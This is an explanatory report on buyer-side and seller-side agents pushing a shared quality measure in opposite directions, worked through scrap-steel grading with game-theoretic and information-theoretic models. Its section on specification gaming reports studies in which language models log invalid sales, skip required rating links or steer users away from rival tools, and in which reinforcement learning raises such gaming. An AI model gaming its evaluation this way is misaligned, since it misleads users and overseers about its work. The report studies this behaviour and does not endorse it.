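# When buyer-side and seller-side AI agents optimise the same measure in opposite directions

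## One number, two learning agents: the setting

A scrap yard sells steel scrap to a mill by the truckload, and the grade of each load sets its price. The yard runs a software agent that chooses which loads to offer, how to stack them and which photographs to send. The mill runs another that decides where to point the cameras and how much weight to give rust. Both agents learn from results. The yard's agent is rewarded for high grades and the mill's for low ones, and neither is rewarded directly for accurate ones.

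The pair of opposed agents is an illustration, but AI is already in commercial use on the buyer's side. BigMint's *Japan* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the steelmaker JFE Steel began commercial operation of an AI system that grades incoming scrap and identifies impurities. Such assessments can directly affect what a supplier is paid. Tata Steel's *material identification in bulk scrap recycling* describes a plant where inspectors photograph each delivery, estimate its yield and penalise the supplier if the estimate deviates from the yield the supplier reported. Payments in other trades also depend on a measure. An insurer pays a hospital according to a severity code, and a benchmark price determines who owes whom on a financial contract.

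This report calls the shared number the *measure*, and what it is meant to track the *true quality*, or q. In the scrap example, q is the amount of usable steel in the load. A *push* is anything an agent does to move the measure without changing true quality. Stacking clean plate on top of rusted plate is a push, but removing the rusted plate isn't, because that changes the load's true quality. *Gaming ability*, or g, is how easily an agent can push. The *reader* is the person, platform or rule that turns the measure into a payment or a choice, and *informativeness* is how much a reader can learn about true quality from the measure. A measure can lose informativeness in several ways, which need different fixes.

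### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A measure of this kind is a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for one nobody can observe directly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but has too little information to act on it, and so acts on a metric M, for instance by accepting every case where M reaches some threshold. The mill's owners are in the same position, because they want to pay for usable steel but can only pay according to a grade.

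The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, warned that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Steele (1999) points out in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Grades may have tracked steel content well for years because no yard could find out which stacking patterns the inspectors missed. The popular version of the law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a later paraphrase and a stronger claim than Goodhart's "will tend to".

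Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind the law, and three of them need no opponent:

- *Regressional.* If M equals G plus random noise, then choosing high values of M also chooses lucky noise, so the best-graded loads are on average worse than their grades. No inexact metric escapes this.
- *Extremal.* Selection drives the metric into a region where the old relation fails, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge can register.
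- *Causal.* The regulator's own intervention breaks the relation. Somebody who sites windmills by a model of wind speed, and builds enough of them, changes the wind.

The fourth mechanism, *adversarial*, involves another agent with its own goals and takes different forms depending on whether the regulator has given that agent an incentive.

Suppose first that there is no incentive. The regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is unrelated to it. The agent sees this and selects cases beforehand using its own metric, M_A = G_A · X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X averages zero, M_A has no correlation with G_A across all cases. But the regulator then keeps the cases with high M_R, which disproportionately have high X, and among those M_A does correlate with G_A. In the scrap trade, X might be the shine of the top layer and G_A the yard's profit margin.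 Without falsifying anything, the yard's agent can offer loads that have both a high margin and a shiny top layer, and the mill's threshold favours shiny loads. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this form with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

When a regulator pays an agent according to a metric, M_R, the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus M_R. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant, and acts on that cause. This is called a cobra effect, after a (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A price that depends on a grade is the same kind of incentive.

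The scheme leaves out the mill's agent. Manheim and Garrabrant always set the agent against a regulator who would prefer the truth, but the mill's agent is rewarded for low grades even when they are undeserved.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

AI researchers have their own terms for pushes. *Specification gaming* is an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that the system's developers or users did not intend. *Reward hacking* means much the same, though some writers use it only for behaviour during reinforcement learning. In this training method, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to repeat the actions that led to high rewards.

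Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply a formal definition. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the total reward it earns on average under two reward functions, one of them the proxy and the other the true objective. The two are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ with

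J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

This means that some change of behaviour improves the proxy score but makes things worse by the true objective. The paper's example is a robot cleaning a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no such change exists. If it rewards only the attic, switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.

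Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Some useful unhackable pairs exist when the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies. The definition is deliberately strict, since a proxy counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A hackable proxy may still do no damage if training never finds the bad policy.

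Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a language model can score well by unintended means. A sales agent on the last day of the quarter can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. A customer-service agent is told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation, and the researchers measure how much more often it omits the link when the customer is angry. An email assistant can tell its user to ignore a message recommending a better email assistant. Other settings include an empty task file, a coding problem with one deliberately wrong test, and a multiple-choice question where the bad answer earns the points. Every frontier model gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models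 did so least often.

To see what training contributes, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. The average rise was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones, perhaps because so much of this training consists of coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models often could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less with the coding problems, and a real deployer would not know every exploit to forbid. Most of the frontier models are from 2025, so their individual rates are out of date. The before-and-after comparison is more relevant to agents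 that keep learning from a price or a score.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a theoretical reason to expect the problem to persist after any particular fix. They prove that an optimised agent under-invests in the aspects of quality its evaluation omits. The proof rests on four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation does not cover all of them, the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and effort is finite. They also assume that the agent acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of qualities, with weight λr + (1 − λ)w on a dimension the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)w on one it omits. The term w is the value the principal (whoever employs the agent) places on the dimension, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour. Returns to effort diminish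 on every dimension.

For example, suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the evaluation covers only one of them. With w = r = 1 and λ = ½, the covered dimension has weight 1 and the other has weight ½. The agent then puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension, while the principal would prefer an even split.

Wang and Huang chose axioms that are hard to deny, but their result depends mostly on the behavioural assumption. Once omitted dimensions are assumed to have a lower relative weight, the shortfall follows quickly. The result no longer follows if quality has a single dimension, if the evaluation covers everything, or if the agent ignores its evaluation. A fifth axiom, about interactions between software tools, is needed only for a further result on agents that use many tools. More importantly for the scrap yard, the theorem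 concerns one optimiser facing a fixed evaluation, and Wang and Huang leave settings with several agents to future work. An opposing agent might supply the missing scrutiny, because it profits from finding rust that the yard's agent has hidden, but it might equally add its own distortions.

### Best responses, equilibrium and zero-sum games

A learning agent is any software that changes its behaviour in response to results. In game theory, an agent's *best response* is the strategy that serves it best given what the other side is currently doing. If the mill's agent samples only the top of the load, for example, the yard's best response is to put the good plate there, and the mill may then do better by sampling deeper. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own alone. This definition concerns only incentives, so a grade in equilibrium can be accurate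 or worthless. Two agents that keep adjusting to each other are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

A *zero-sum game* is a contest in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Once a sale is certain, its price is zero-sum, since each extra euro for the yard comes from the mill. But whether the sale happens is not zero-sum. Suppose the mill would pay up to €400 a tonne and the yard would accept anything above €300. A sale at any price in between leaves them €100 a tonne better off together, and they lose all of that if they fight over the grade until the mill walks away. Whatever they spend on trying to influence the grade is also lost. Real buyers and sellers are therefore rarely in a pure zero-sum game. They share an interest in a measure good enough to trade on, although each would like it to err in its own favour.

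### Both agents push, or one produces and the other scores

The effect of a second agent depends a good deal on where its influence enters.

In one arrangement, both agents try to move the number itself. The metals trade has a version of this without AI. Law Insider's *Common use of Method for Determining Final Analysis Clause in Contracts* reproduces terms for copper concentrate under which seller and buyer assay the metal content independently, and the mean of their results binds both if the difference is within agreed "splitting limits". If the difference exceeds the limits, an independent umpire laboratory makes a third analysis, as Murray of Asahi Refining Canada explains. Murray says the parties usually negotiate the limit, often with little regard for how precisely anyone can measure. Within the limit, a seller who overstates the metal content by 0.1 percentage points raises the mean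 by 0.05, and the buyer can cancel this by understating the content by the same amount. Some contracts discourage this. One in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* charges the umpire's fee to the party whose result is farther from the umpire's.

Price benchmarks work on the same principle at a much larger scale. Duffie and Dworczak (2014) note in *Robust Benchmark Design* that the inputs are the reports or transactions of agents whose profits depend on the outcome. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, where the benchmark was the volume-weighted average price of all trades. The manipulator held outside contracts that gained or lost 40 for each point the benchmark moved, and it could shift the price of every order it placed by a chosen offset.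 The researchers searched for equilibria by simulating combinations of strategies and checking whether any trader would gain by deviating. In every market they tried, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used an offset of 2,500, although 5,000 was available. It lost money on its trades but made more than that back through the contracts. The ordinary traders gained from the manipulator's bad trades, while parties outside the market who held the opposite side of the benchmark lost. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies generated by deep reinforcement learning in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* and reported the same pattern of gains and losses.

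Those losers never trade in either model, so nobody counters the manipulation. A learning agent also doesn't always discover it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built a simulated market where they had established that profitable manipulation was possible. They then tested whether reinforcement learning and a conventional method, which estimated how trades move prices, could find it from the same amount of data. Neither method found it when prices were very volatile. When volatility was low, the conventional method did better. An agent's ability to manipulate a market evidently depends on how noisy the market is as well as on how capable the agent is.

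In the other arrangement, one agent produces the thing to be scored and the other learns how to score it. For example, a job applicant rewrites a CV, perhaps with a language model's help, and the employer's screening software learns from past hires which features to reward. The applicant's and employer's interests are less opposed than those of the scrap yard and the mill, because the employer wants good candidates to score high and loses only when a rewrite earns a higher score than the candidate deserves. Scrap can fall under either arrangement, depending on the contract. If the contract averages two assays, both sides try to move the score. If the mill's cameras alone determine the score, the mill is the scorer and benefits when it is low.

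Similarly, in AI training, a model and the evaluator that scores it adapt to each other over successive rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the two often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This claim is one part of a hypothesis about why reward hacking grows with capability, and it is not yet established. The same could plausibly happen with screening software, since employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have turned out.

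## What it means for a measure to stop measuring

A measure can be wrong and still informative. If every load's grade is two points too high, a mill that knows this can subtract two and pay for the right amount of steel. But if a good load and a bad one get the same grade, the mill can't tell them apart by adjusting the grade. To judge what opposed agents do to a measure, we therefore have to define what a reader can learn from it, and there are at least three ways to do that.

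### Three definitions of informativeness

The most familiar is the correlation between the measure m and true quality q:

r = Cov(q, m) / (σ_q σ_m)

Here Cov is the covariance and the σs are standard deviations. r runs from −1 to 1, and r² is the share of the variance in q that the best straight-line prediction from m accounts for. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses this definition in a model of a designer, such as a search engine or a bank, that must judge websites or people from data they can manipulate. The designer's loss of information is σ_q²(1 − r²), the average squared error of the best straight-line prediction.

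Correlation measures only straight-line relations, though. Suppose five loads have true qualities 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a clerk records them in a fixed code as 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. The correlation is only 0.3, so a straight line accounts for 9% of the variance, but anyone with the key to the code can recover every true quality exactly.

A second definition avoids this problem by measuring how much uncertainty about q remains once the reader has seen m. One way to quantify that uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the ps are the probabilities of the possible qualities and the result is in bits. With five equally likely qualities, the reader starts with 2.32 bits of uncertainty, and the clerk's code plus its key reduces this to zero. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between qualities, so doubt between 1 and 2 counts the same as doubt between 1 and 5. Where distance matters, it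 is better to use the remaining variance of q after the reader has seen m.

The third definition is the value of the decisions that the measure supports, which is the reader's expected payoff when choosing with the measure minus the best expected payoff without it. An exercise in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that this can differ from the amount of uncertainty removed. In a scrap-trade version of the exercise, half of all loads are good, and the mill must accept or reject each one. A camera that is right 75% of the time raises the mill's success rate from 50% to 75%. The mill then adds a second, equally accurate camera with independent errors. When the two agree, the mill can be 90% sure, and when they disagree, it is back to even odds. Average uncertainty falls from 0.81 to 0.67 bits, but the mill still decides correctly 75% of the time, because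 overruling the first camera never improves its odds. The second camera would be worth having if the mill were instead deciding whether to pay a premium that makes sense only for loads at least 80% likely to be good.

The value of a measure thus depends on what the reader is deciding. The mathematician David Blackwell's comparison of experiments avoids this dependence by ranking one measure above another only if it is at least as valuable for every decision and every prior belief. An "experiment" is a table giving the probability of each reading for each true state. *Garbling* an experiment means replacing each reading by another, possibly at random, without looking at the true state again. Forgetting what the second camera showed, for example, is a garbling of the two-camera system. By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every decision exactly when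 the second is a garbling of the first. One direction is easy to prove, since anyone who has the original readings can garble them and then decide as if they had only the garbled ones. The other direction is harder. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence between ways of comparing experiments and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

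Such a demanding standard leaves many pairs of measures unranked, including some where one measure plainly removes more uncertainty. In *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) construct a case with three states, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and two actions. The first action earns 1 in state 1, the second earns 1 in state 2, and neither earns anything in state 0. Signal A leaves 1.25 bits of uncertainty on average and signal B leaves 0.91, but A gives the higher expected payoff, 1/2 against 3/8. This is because B is good at identifying state 0, where the choice of action makes no difference, and worse than A at identifying state 1. A scrap grade could likewise give a lot of detail about differences that don't affect what the steel is worth.

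All three definitions agree when m equals q plus an independent error, and q and the error are both normally distributed. If the spread of q stays the same, a larger error variance then lowers r², leaves more uncertainty about q and makes the measure less useful for decisions. Frankel and Kartik warn that less information in their sense generally means less information in Blackwell's sense only when true quality and gaming ability are jointly normal.

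### Five ways for a measure to fail

The table shows five things that can happen to the grades of loads whose true qualities are 1 to 5. An informed reader is someone who knows how grades come about in general, including how large the pushes usually are, but doesn't know what happened to any particular load.

| Failure | Grades for q = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Correlation with q | Can an informed reader recover q? |
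|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 | Yes: subtract 2 |
| Muddling | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 0.3 | Only in part |
| Pooling | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | Undefined | No |
| Inversion | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | Yes: subtract the grade from 6 |
| Drift | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 one month; 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 the next | 1 within each month, 0.82 across both | Yes, given the current shift |

A *shift* doesn't make the grades less informative, although a mill that doesn't know about it will overpay for every load. In Frankel and Kartik's model, if everyone has the same gaming ability, the data fully reveal true quality, however strongly the decision depends on the data. This requires room at the top of the scale. If grades stopped at 5, the same two-point push would produce 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, and the mill could no longer tell the three best loads apart.

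The grades in the *muddling* row are the same numbers as the clerk's code, but there is no key. They arose from net pushes of +2, −1, +2, −2 and −1 on individual loads, perhaps because some yards can push more cheaply than others or some inspectors look harder. A reader who knows that pushes of these sizes occur can't tell whether a load graded 3 was a 1 pushed up by two, a 4 pushed down by one or a 5 pushed down by two. A load graded 5 must be a 3 pushed up by two, since no load is better than 5. The reader can therefore learn something about q from a grade, but not always its exact value.

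The muddled grades have a correlation of 0.59 with the net pushes, about twice their correlation with true quality, so a high grade is better evidence of successful pushing than of good steel. The term "muddled" comes from *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), which found that as the incentive to take higher actions grows, those actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about what people would have done anyway.

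*Pooling* destroys all the information. When every load gets a 10, correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero, but the other two definitions still apply. All 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain, and the grade can't improve any decision. The reader's best guess for each load is the average quality, 3. The mill could correct for a shift by interpreting the grades differently, but it can't undo pooling that way and would need a different source of evidence.

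Under *inversion*, the informed reader loses no information, because reversibly relabelling a measure's outputs doesn't change its place in Blackwell's ranking. But a mill that takes the grades at face value pays the most for the worst load. Squaring the correlation hides the inversion, since r² is 1 for both the inverted and the shifted grades. Inversion can occur in Frankel and Kartik's model if low-quality agents tend to be better at gaming and the decision depends strongly enough on the data. They think such a link between low quality and gaming is plausible on sales platforms, where sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

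Inversion can also affect only part of a scale, and it doesn't require gaming. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* recounts an example by Lagziel and Lehrer in which an editor receives referees' grades on a nine-point scale from C− to A+. A referee reports a paper's true grade 80% of the time and otherwise errs by exactly two levels, up or down with equal probability. If the editor publishes only the top-rated 5% of papers, their average quality is close to B+. If the editor publishes the top 13% instead, the average rises to A−. This happens because excellent papers are rare. If true B+ papers are more than eight times as common as true A papers, most papers graded A are really B+ papers that the referee overrated. Grades could correlate fairly well with quality over the whole scale even though the ranking is reversed at the top, where the editor makes decisions.

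*Drift* makes an old reading rule inaccurate. In the first month the mill learns to subtract 2 from each grade. When the shift becomes 4, this rule overestimates every load by two points, for an average squared error of 4. Guessing 3 every time would give an average squared error of 2. A measure that correlates perfectly with quality within each month can therefore do more harm than a pooled one if the reader is slow to notice the change.

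The reader's own behaviour can cause drift. Frankel and Kartik describe a designer who estimates how data relates to quality before anyone has a reason to game the data, then adopts a decision rule based on that estimate. People respond to the rule, and the estimate stops being accurate. In their model, if quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the manipulability parameter is also 1, the designer starts with a rule that treats each extra point of data as one extra point of quality. Once the rule is in use, an extra point predicts only half a point of quality. The rule has caused muddling as well as drift, so learning the new slope won't recover the information about quality that the muddling has hidden.

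### A false alarm: falling correlation without gaming

Suppose that m = q + e, where e is measurement noise with variance 0.25, independent of q, and both are normally distributed. Suppose also that neither agent tries to shift m. The variance of q is initially 1, so the measure explains 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the variance in q. Then the loads really do become more alike, perhaps because the worst yards have cleaned up their scrap, and the variance of q falls to 0.25. The share explained drops to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25), or 50%. Somebody who monitors only the correlation will wrongly conclude that the agents have started gaming the grades.

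The uncertainty left tells the opposite story. With normal distributions, the variance of q that remains after reading the measure is

σ_q²σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_e² is the variance of the noise. This falls from 0.2 to 0.125, which means that the mill knows each load's quality more precisely than before. The mill has also lost some of its need for a grade. If its payoff is minus the squared error of its estimate, grading used to improve that payoff by 0.8 over guessing the average, and now improves it by only 0.125. The decisions have become easier to make without the measure.

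A real deterioration can produce the same fall in the share explained. If the variance of q stays at 1 and the variance of the error rises from 0.25 to 1, the measure again explains 50%, but the remaining variance is 0.5, four times as much as in the false alarm. Blackwell's framework separates the two cases because it defines an experiment by the probabilities of each reading *given* the true state. Those probabilities haven't changed in the false alarm, but in the real deterioration the new grades are a garbling of the old ones. The mill could check for this by melting a sample of loads and comparing the steel recovered with the grades. It should look at the errors as well as the correlation.

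Statisticians call this effect range restriction. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students, whose intelligence may vary so little that it correlates only weakly with their later success, even if it matters a great deal in the whole population. Range restriction also affects comparisons between instruments. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compares a wearable device's blood oxygen readings with a reference instrument's. After exercise, the reference values for the healthy young volunteers ranged only from 96% to 99%, and changing one of the device's twenty readings by a few points appreciably altered the correlation. The researchers attribute the low correlation to the volunteers' similarity. On that explanation, the low correlation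 doesn't count against the device, but only close agreement between the readings would count in its favour.

### A model with two pushes

The following model is an invented illustration. It adapts the one in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, where a single agent inflates the data and the designer wants an accurate answer, by adding a second agent that pushes the other way. The measure and the payment are

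m = q + s − b

y = βm + c.

The seller's push s raises the measure and the buyer's push b lowers it, while q stays the same. The buyer pays the seller y, which rises by a positive amount β for each extra point of the measure, and c is a fixed amount that neither agent can influence. The seller's gaming ability is g_S and the buyer's is g_B, both positive.

The seller chooses s to maximise y − s²/(2g_S), and the buyer chooses b to maximise −y − b²/(2g_B). The second term in each expression is the effort of pushing. It grows with the square of the push, so each further point takes more effort than the last. For instance, rearranging the top layer of a load is easy, but hiding rust all the way down is hard. Doubling an agent's gaming ability halves the effort needed for any given push.

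To find the seller's best push, substitute the payment rule into its objective:

β(q + s − b) + c − s²/(2g_S).

A small increase in s brings in β per point and costs s/g_S per point. The seller gains by pushing further until the two are equal, so

s = βg_S.

The buyer's objective is −β(q + s − b) − c − b²/(2g_B). An extra point of b saves it β and costs b/g_B, which gives

b = βg_B.

With β = 2 and g_S = 1, for example, the seller's first point of push costs 0.5, the second 1.5 and the third 2.5. Each point earns 2, so the seller stops at s = 2. A buyer with half the gaming ability, g_B = 0.5, stops at b = 1.

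Neither agent's push depends on the other's, or on q, because the payment is linear in the measure. A point is worth β at any value of the measure, so each agent has the same best push whatever its opponent does, and the two pushes form an equilibrium. With a bonus for grades above some threshold, the seller would have to consider how far the buyer was likely to push the grade down.

The model also treats the sale as certain and leaves out measurement noise. It omits the steel's value to the buyer, but adding that value would not change b, since no push alters the steel. The model leaves a gap between m and q that depends on β and the two gaming abilities, and a reader can correct for it only as far as those abilities are known.

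## When opposite pushes cancel

In the worked model, the gap between m and q is β(g_S − g_B), because the seller adds βg_S to the grade and the buyer subtracts βg_B. If the two agents are equally good at gaming, there is no gap. For example, with β = 1 and g_S = g_B = 1, the seller pushes every grade up by 1 and the buyer pushes it down by 1, so m = q. A reader who takes the grades at face value then gets the right answer, even without knowing about the pushing.

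### An accurate grade at a price

Each agent spends 1²/2 = 0.5 on its push and gains nothing, because the two pushes cancel. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither will stop alone. A seller who stops while the buyer carries on saves 0.5, but the grade and the payment both fall by 1. The table shows each agent's payoff relative to what it would get if neither pushed, assuming each can push only by 1 or not at all. The seller's figure comes first.

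| | Buyer pushes | Buyer doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Seller pushes | −0.5, −0.5 | +0.5, −1 |
| Seller doesn't push | −1, +0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is 0.5 better off pushing, whatever the other side does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents push and both end up worse off than if neither had. Their pushes cancel, so the grade stays accurate and the only loss is the wasted effort.

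The waste grows with the square of the stakes, β. Each agent spends (βg)²/(2g), or β²g/2, so raising β from 1 to 2 quadruples each side's spending from 0.5 to 2. The stakes can be very high for price benchmarks because the contracts that settle on a benchmark often have a much larger volume than the trades that determine it.

Having an opponent also protects the measure against some kinds of change. Suppose both sides upgrade their agents, and each agent's gaming ability rises from 1 to 3. With β = 1, each agent now pushes by 3 and spends 1.5, but the grade still equals q. If only the seller could push, the same upgrade would raise every grade by two points, and a mill using its old reading rule would overpay until it noticed. With two opposed agents, the reader needs to know only the difference between their abilities. That difference may well be steadier than either ability, for instance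 if both sides buy their agents from the same few suppliers.

The abilities don't have to be equal, as long as everybody knows them. With β = 2, g_S = 1 and g_B = 0.5, the seller pushes by 2 and the buyer by 1, so every grade is one point too high and every payment two units too high. The parties can set the fixed amount c to −2, which makes the payment exactly 2q. Both agents still push. The deduction applies whether or not the seller pushes, so an honest seller would be underpaid.

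### Signal jamming

Economists call this *signal jamming*, a term from Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986). In their model, an established firm faces a new competitor that doesn't know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. The established firm therefore has a reason to depress that profit, for example by cutting prices. The newcomer knows what kind of firm it is up against, so it can work out how much predation to expect and allow for it. But the established firm still has to depress the newcomer's profit, because otherwise the newcomer would allow for predation that wasn't happening, overestimate its own prospects and stay.

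Two other well-known models work the same way. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, a manager's output depends on talent, effort and luck, and employers estimate talent by subtracting the effort they expect from the output they see. Managers work hard to look talented. Employers already expect this effort, so it doesn't raise their estimate, but a manager who slacked off would look less talented than they really were. In Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, managers inflate this year's profits at the expense of later ones. Investors discount the reported profits by the right amount, but they would discount honest profits too, so managers keep inflating theirs.

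The same reasoning applies to the scrap yard. Suppose only the yard can push, with β = 1 and g_S = 1, and the mill expects a push of 1 and subtracts it. An honestly presented load of true quality 4 gets a grade of 4, but the mill pays for a quality of 3. The yard can recover the missing point by spending 0.5 on a push.

In this version there is no opposing agent, and the grade remains fully informative because the reader can predict the push and correct for it. An opposing agent would remove the bias from the grade itself. This matters most for readers who don't know to correct for it, such as an analyst who uses a mill's published grades to compare scrap from different regions.

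People don't always make these corrections well. *Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* reports a laboratory experiment in which entrants decided whether to be in a market without knowing the level of demand. When demand was high, an incumbent could jam this signal by secretly driving entrants' profits below zero. Incumbents jammed more when the experiment made future rounds count for more, as theory predicts. But entrants also stayed out by mistake when the incumbent hadn't jammed. An observer in the theory would have interpreted the profits correctly on average, so "nobody is fooled" is better read as a claim about ideal reasoners than as a forecast.

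Even ideal reasoners can lose information if the agent that pushes knows the truth and adapts its push to fit it. In a model by Rasmusen (1997), an incumbent knows the size of the market, while a potential rival sees only profits that the incumbent can manipulate. Depending on how valuable a monopoly is and how likely the market is to be large, the equilibrium may reveal the market's size or hide it by making profits look the same in large and small markets. The yard's agent may also know q, but in the worked model this makes no difference because the best push is the same for every load.

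### Sealed offers and lost trades

The worked model assumes the sale will happen, so pushing wastes only effort. When the parties can fail to agree, pushing may also prevent the sale. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a deal in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed offer. The good is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c, and neither knows the other's figure. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, at a price that depends on both offers. Here a push is the difference between a trader's offer and their true figure.

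Suppose that v and c are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the price is the midpoint of the two offers. In one equilibrium,

seller's ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

buyer's bid = 2v/3 + 1/12.

To see where the buyer's formula comes from, consider what happens if the buyer raises a bid of p very slightly. The higher bid wins a few extra trades, each worth v − p to the buyer. But it also raises the price, by half the increase in the bid, in every trade that would have happened anyway. Under the seller's formula, asks start at 1/4 and spread evenly upwards from there. The chance of a trade at the old bid is thus proportional to p − 1/4. The two effects balance when

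v − p = (p − 1/4)/2,

which rearranges to p = 2v/3 + 1/12. A similar calculation gives the seller's ask.

A buyer with value v = 0.8 bids 0.617, and a seller with cost c = 0.2 asks 0.383. The bid is 0.183 below the buyer's value, and the ask is 0.183 above the seller's cost. They trade at 0.5, the same price they would have reached by being honest.

If v = 0.5 and c = 0.3, the bid is 0.417 and the ask is 0.45, so there is no deal, although a trade would have gained the pair 0.2. In general, they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. This rules out 44% of worthwhile trades. Since these are the least valuable ones, the pair lose about 16% of the possible gains.

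Anyone who knows the buyer's formula can turn a bid back into a value by computing v = 1.5 × bid − 0.125. The two pushes cancel exactly only when v and c add up to 1. With v = 0.9 and c = 0.5, for example, the traders agree on 0.633, whereas honest offers would have given 0.7. But the price always equals two thirds of the honest midpoint plus 1/6, so a reader can still work out the honest midpoint from the price.

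Agents could plausibly arrive at this equilibrium by adapting to each other. In *Computing Best-Response Strategies in Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012), a solver that started from truthful bidding found it after several iterations. In another equilibrium, the buyer bids 0.5 whenever v is at least 0.5 and otherwise bids 0, while the seller asks 0.5 whenever c is at most 0.5 and otherwise asks 1. Neither gains by deviating. A bid then reveals only which half of the range v lies in, and every trade happens at 0.5. The same auction can therefore produce either readable offers or pooling, depending on which strategies the traders settle on.

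Changing the auction so that both sides do best by being honest doesn't eliminate lost trades either, because the rules that keep them honest have to block some worthwhile trades.

Real bargainers are also less evenly matched than the ones in this model. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyer and seller take turns making offers. More patient buyers paid lower prices, and experienced bargainers captured more of the gains from trade.

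Adding traders reduces the incentive to push. The lone buyer bids low because the bid helps to set the price. In a large market, any one bid rarely affects the price, but a bid that is too low still misses trades. Roughly, it isn't profitable to shade an offer by much more than the distance between neighbouring offers. With a hundred offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that distance is only 0.01. The losses shrink even faster than the pushes, because smaller pushes block fewer trades and the blocked trades are worth less. Halving the push cuts the lost gains to about a quarter. This matters for *Price Discovery* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2018), which uses double auctions as a simple model of how commodity markets determine prices.

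### Opposite bets on the same price

Two parties to a financial contract are more like the yard and the mill, because they have exactly opposite interests in the price that settles it. Horst and Naujokat (2009), in *Illiquidity and Derivative Valuation*, modelled several large traders who hold options on an illiquid share, meaning one whose price moves noticeably when they trade. Each trader can buy or sell the share to influence what the option pays. If the traders care only about their average profit, and one owes exactly what the other is due, none of them manipulates the price in equilibrium.

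The reason is easiest to see with simple contracts. Suppose trader j receives h_j for each point of the share's final price, each share bought raises the price by λ, and the trading cost per share is κ times the speed of net buying. Horst and Naujokat's equilibrium condition then becomes

net buying speed = λ(h₁ + … + h_N) / (κ(N + 1)),

where N is the number of traders. With two traders, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, the right-hand side is zero and the price stays put. The traders are still pushing, though. If λ and κ are both 1, the first buys at a speed of 1 and the second sells at a speed of 1, so in effect they trade with each other.

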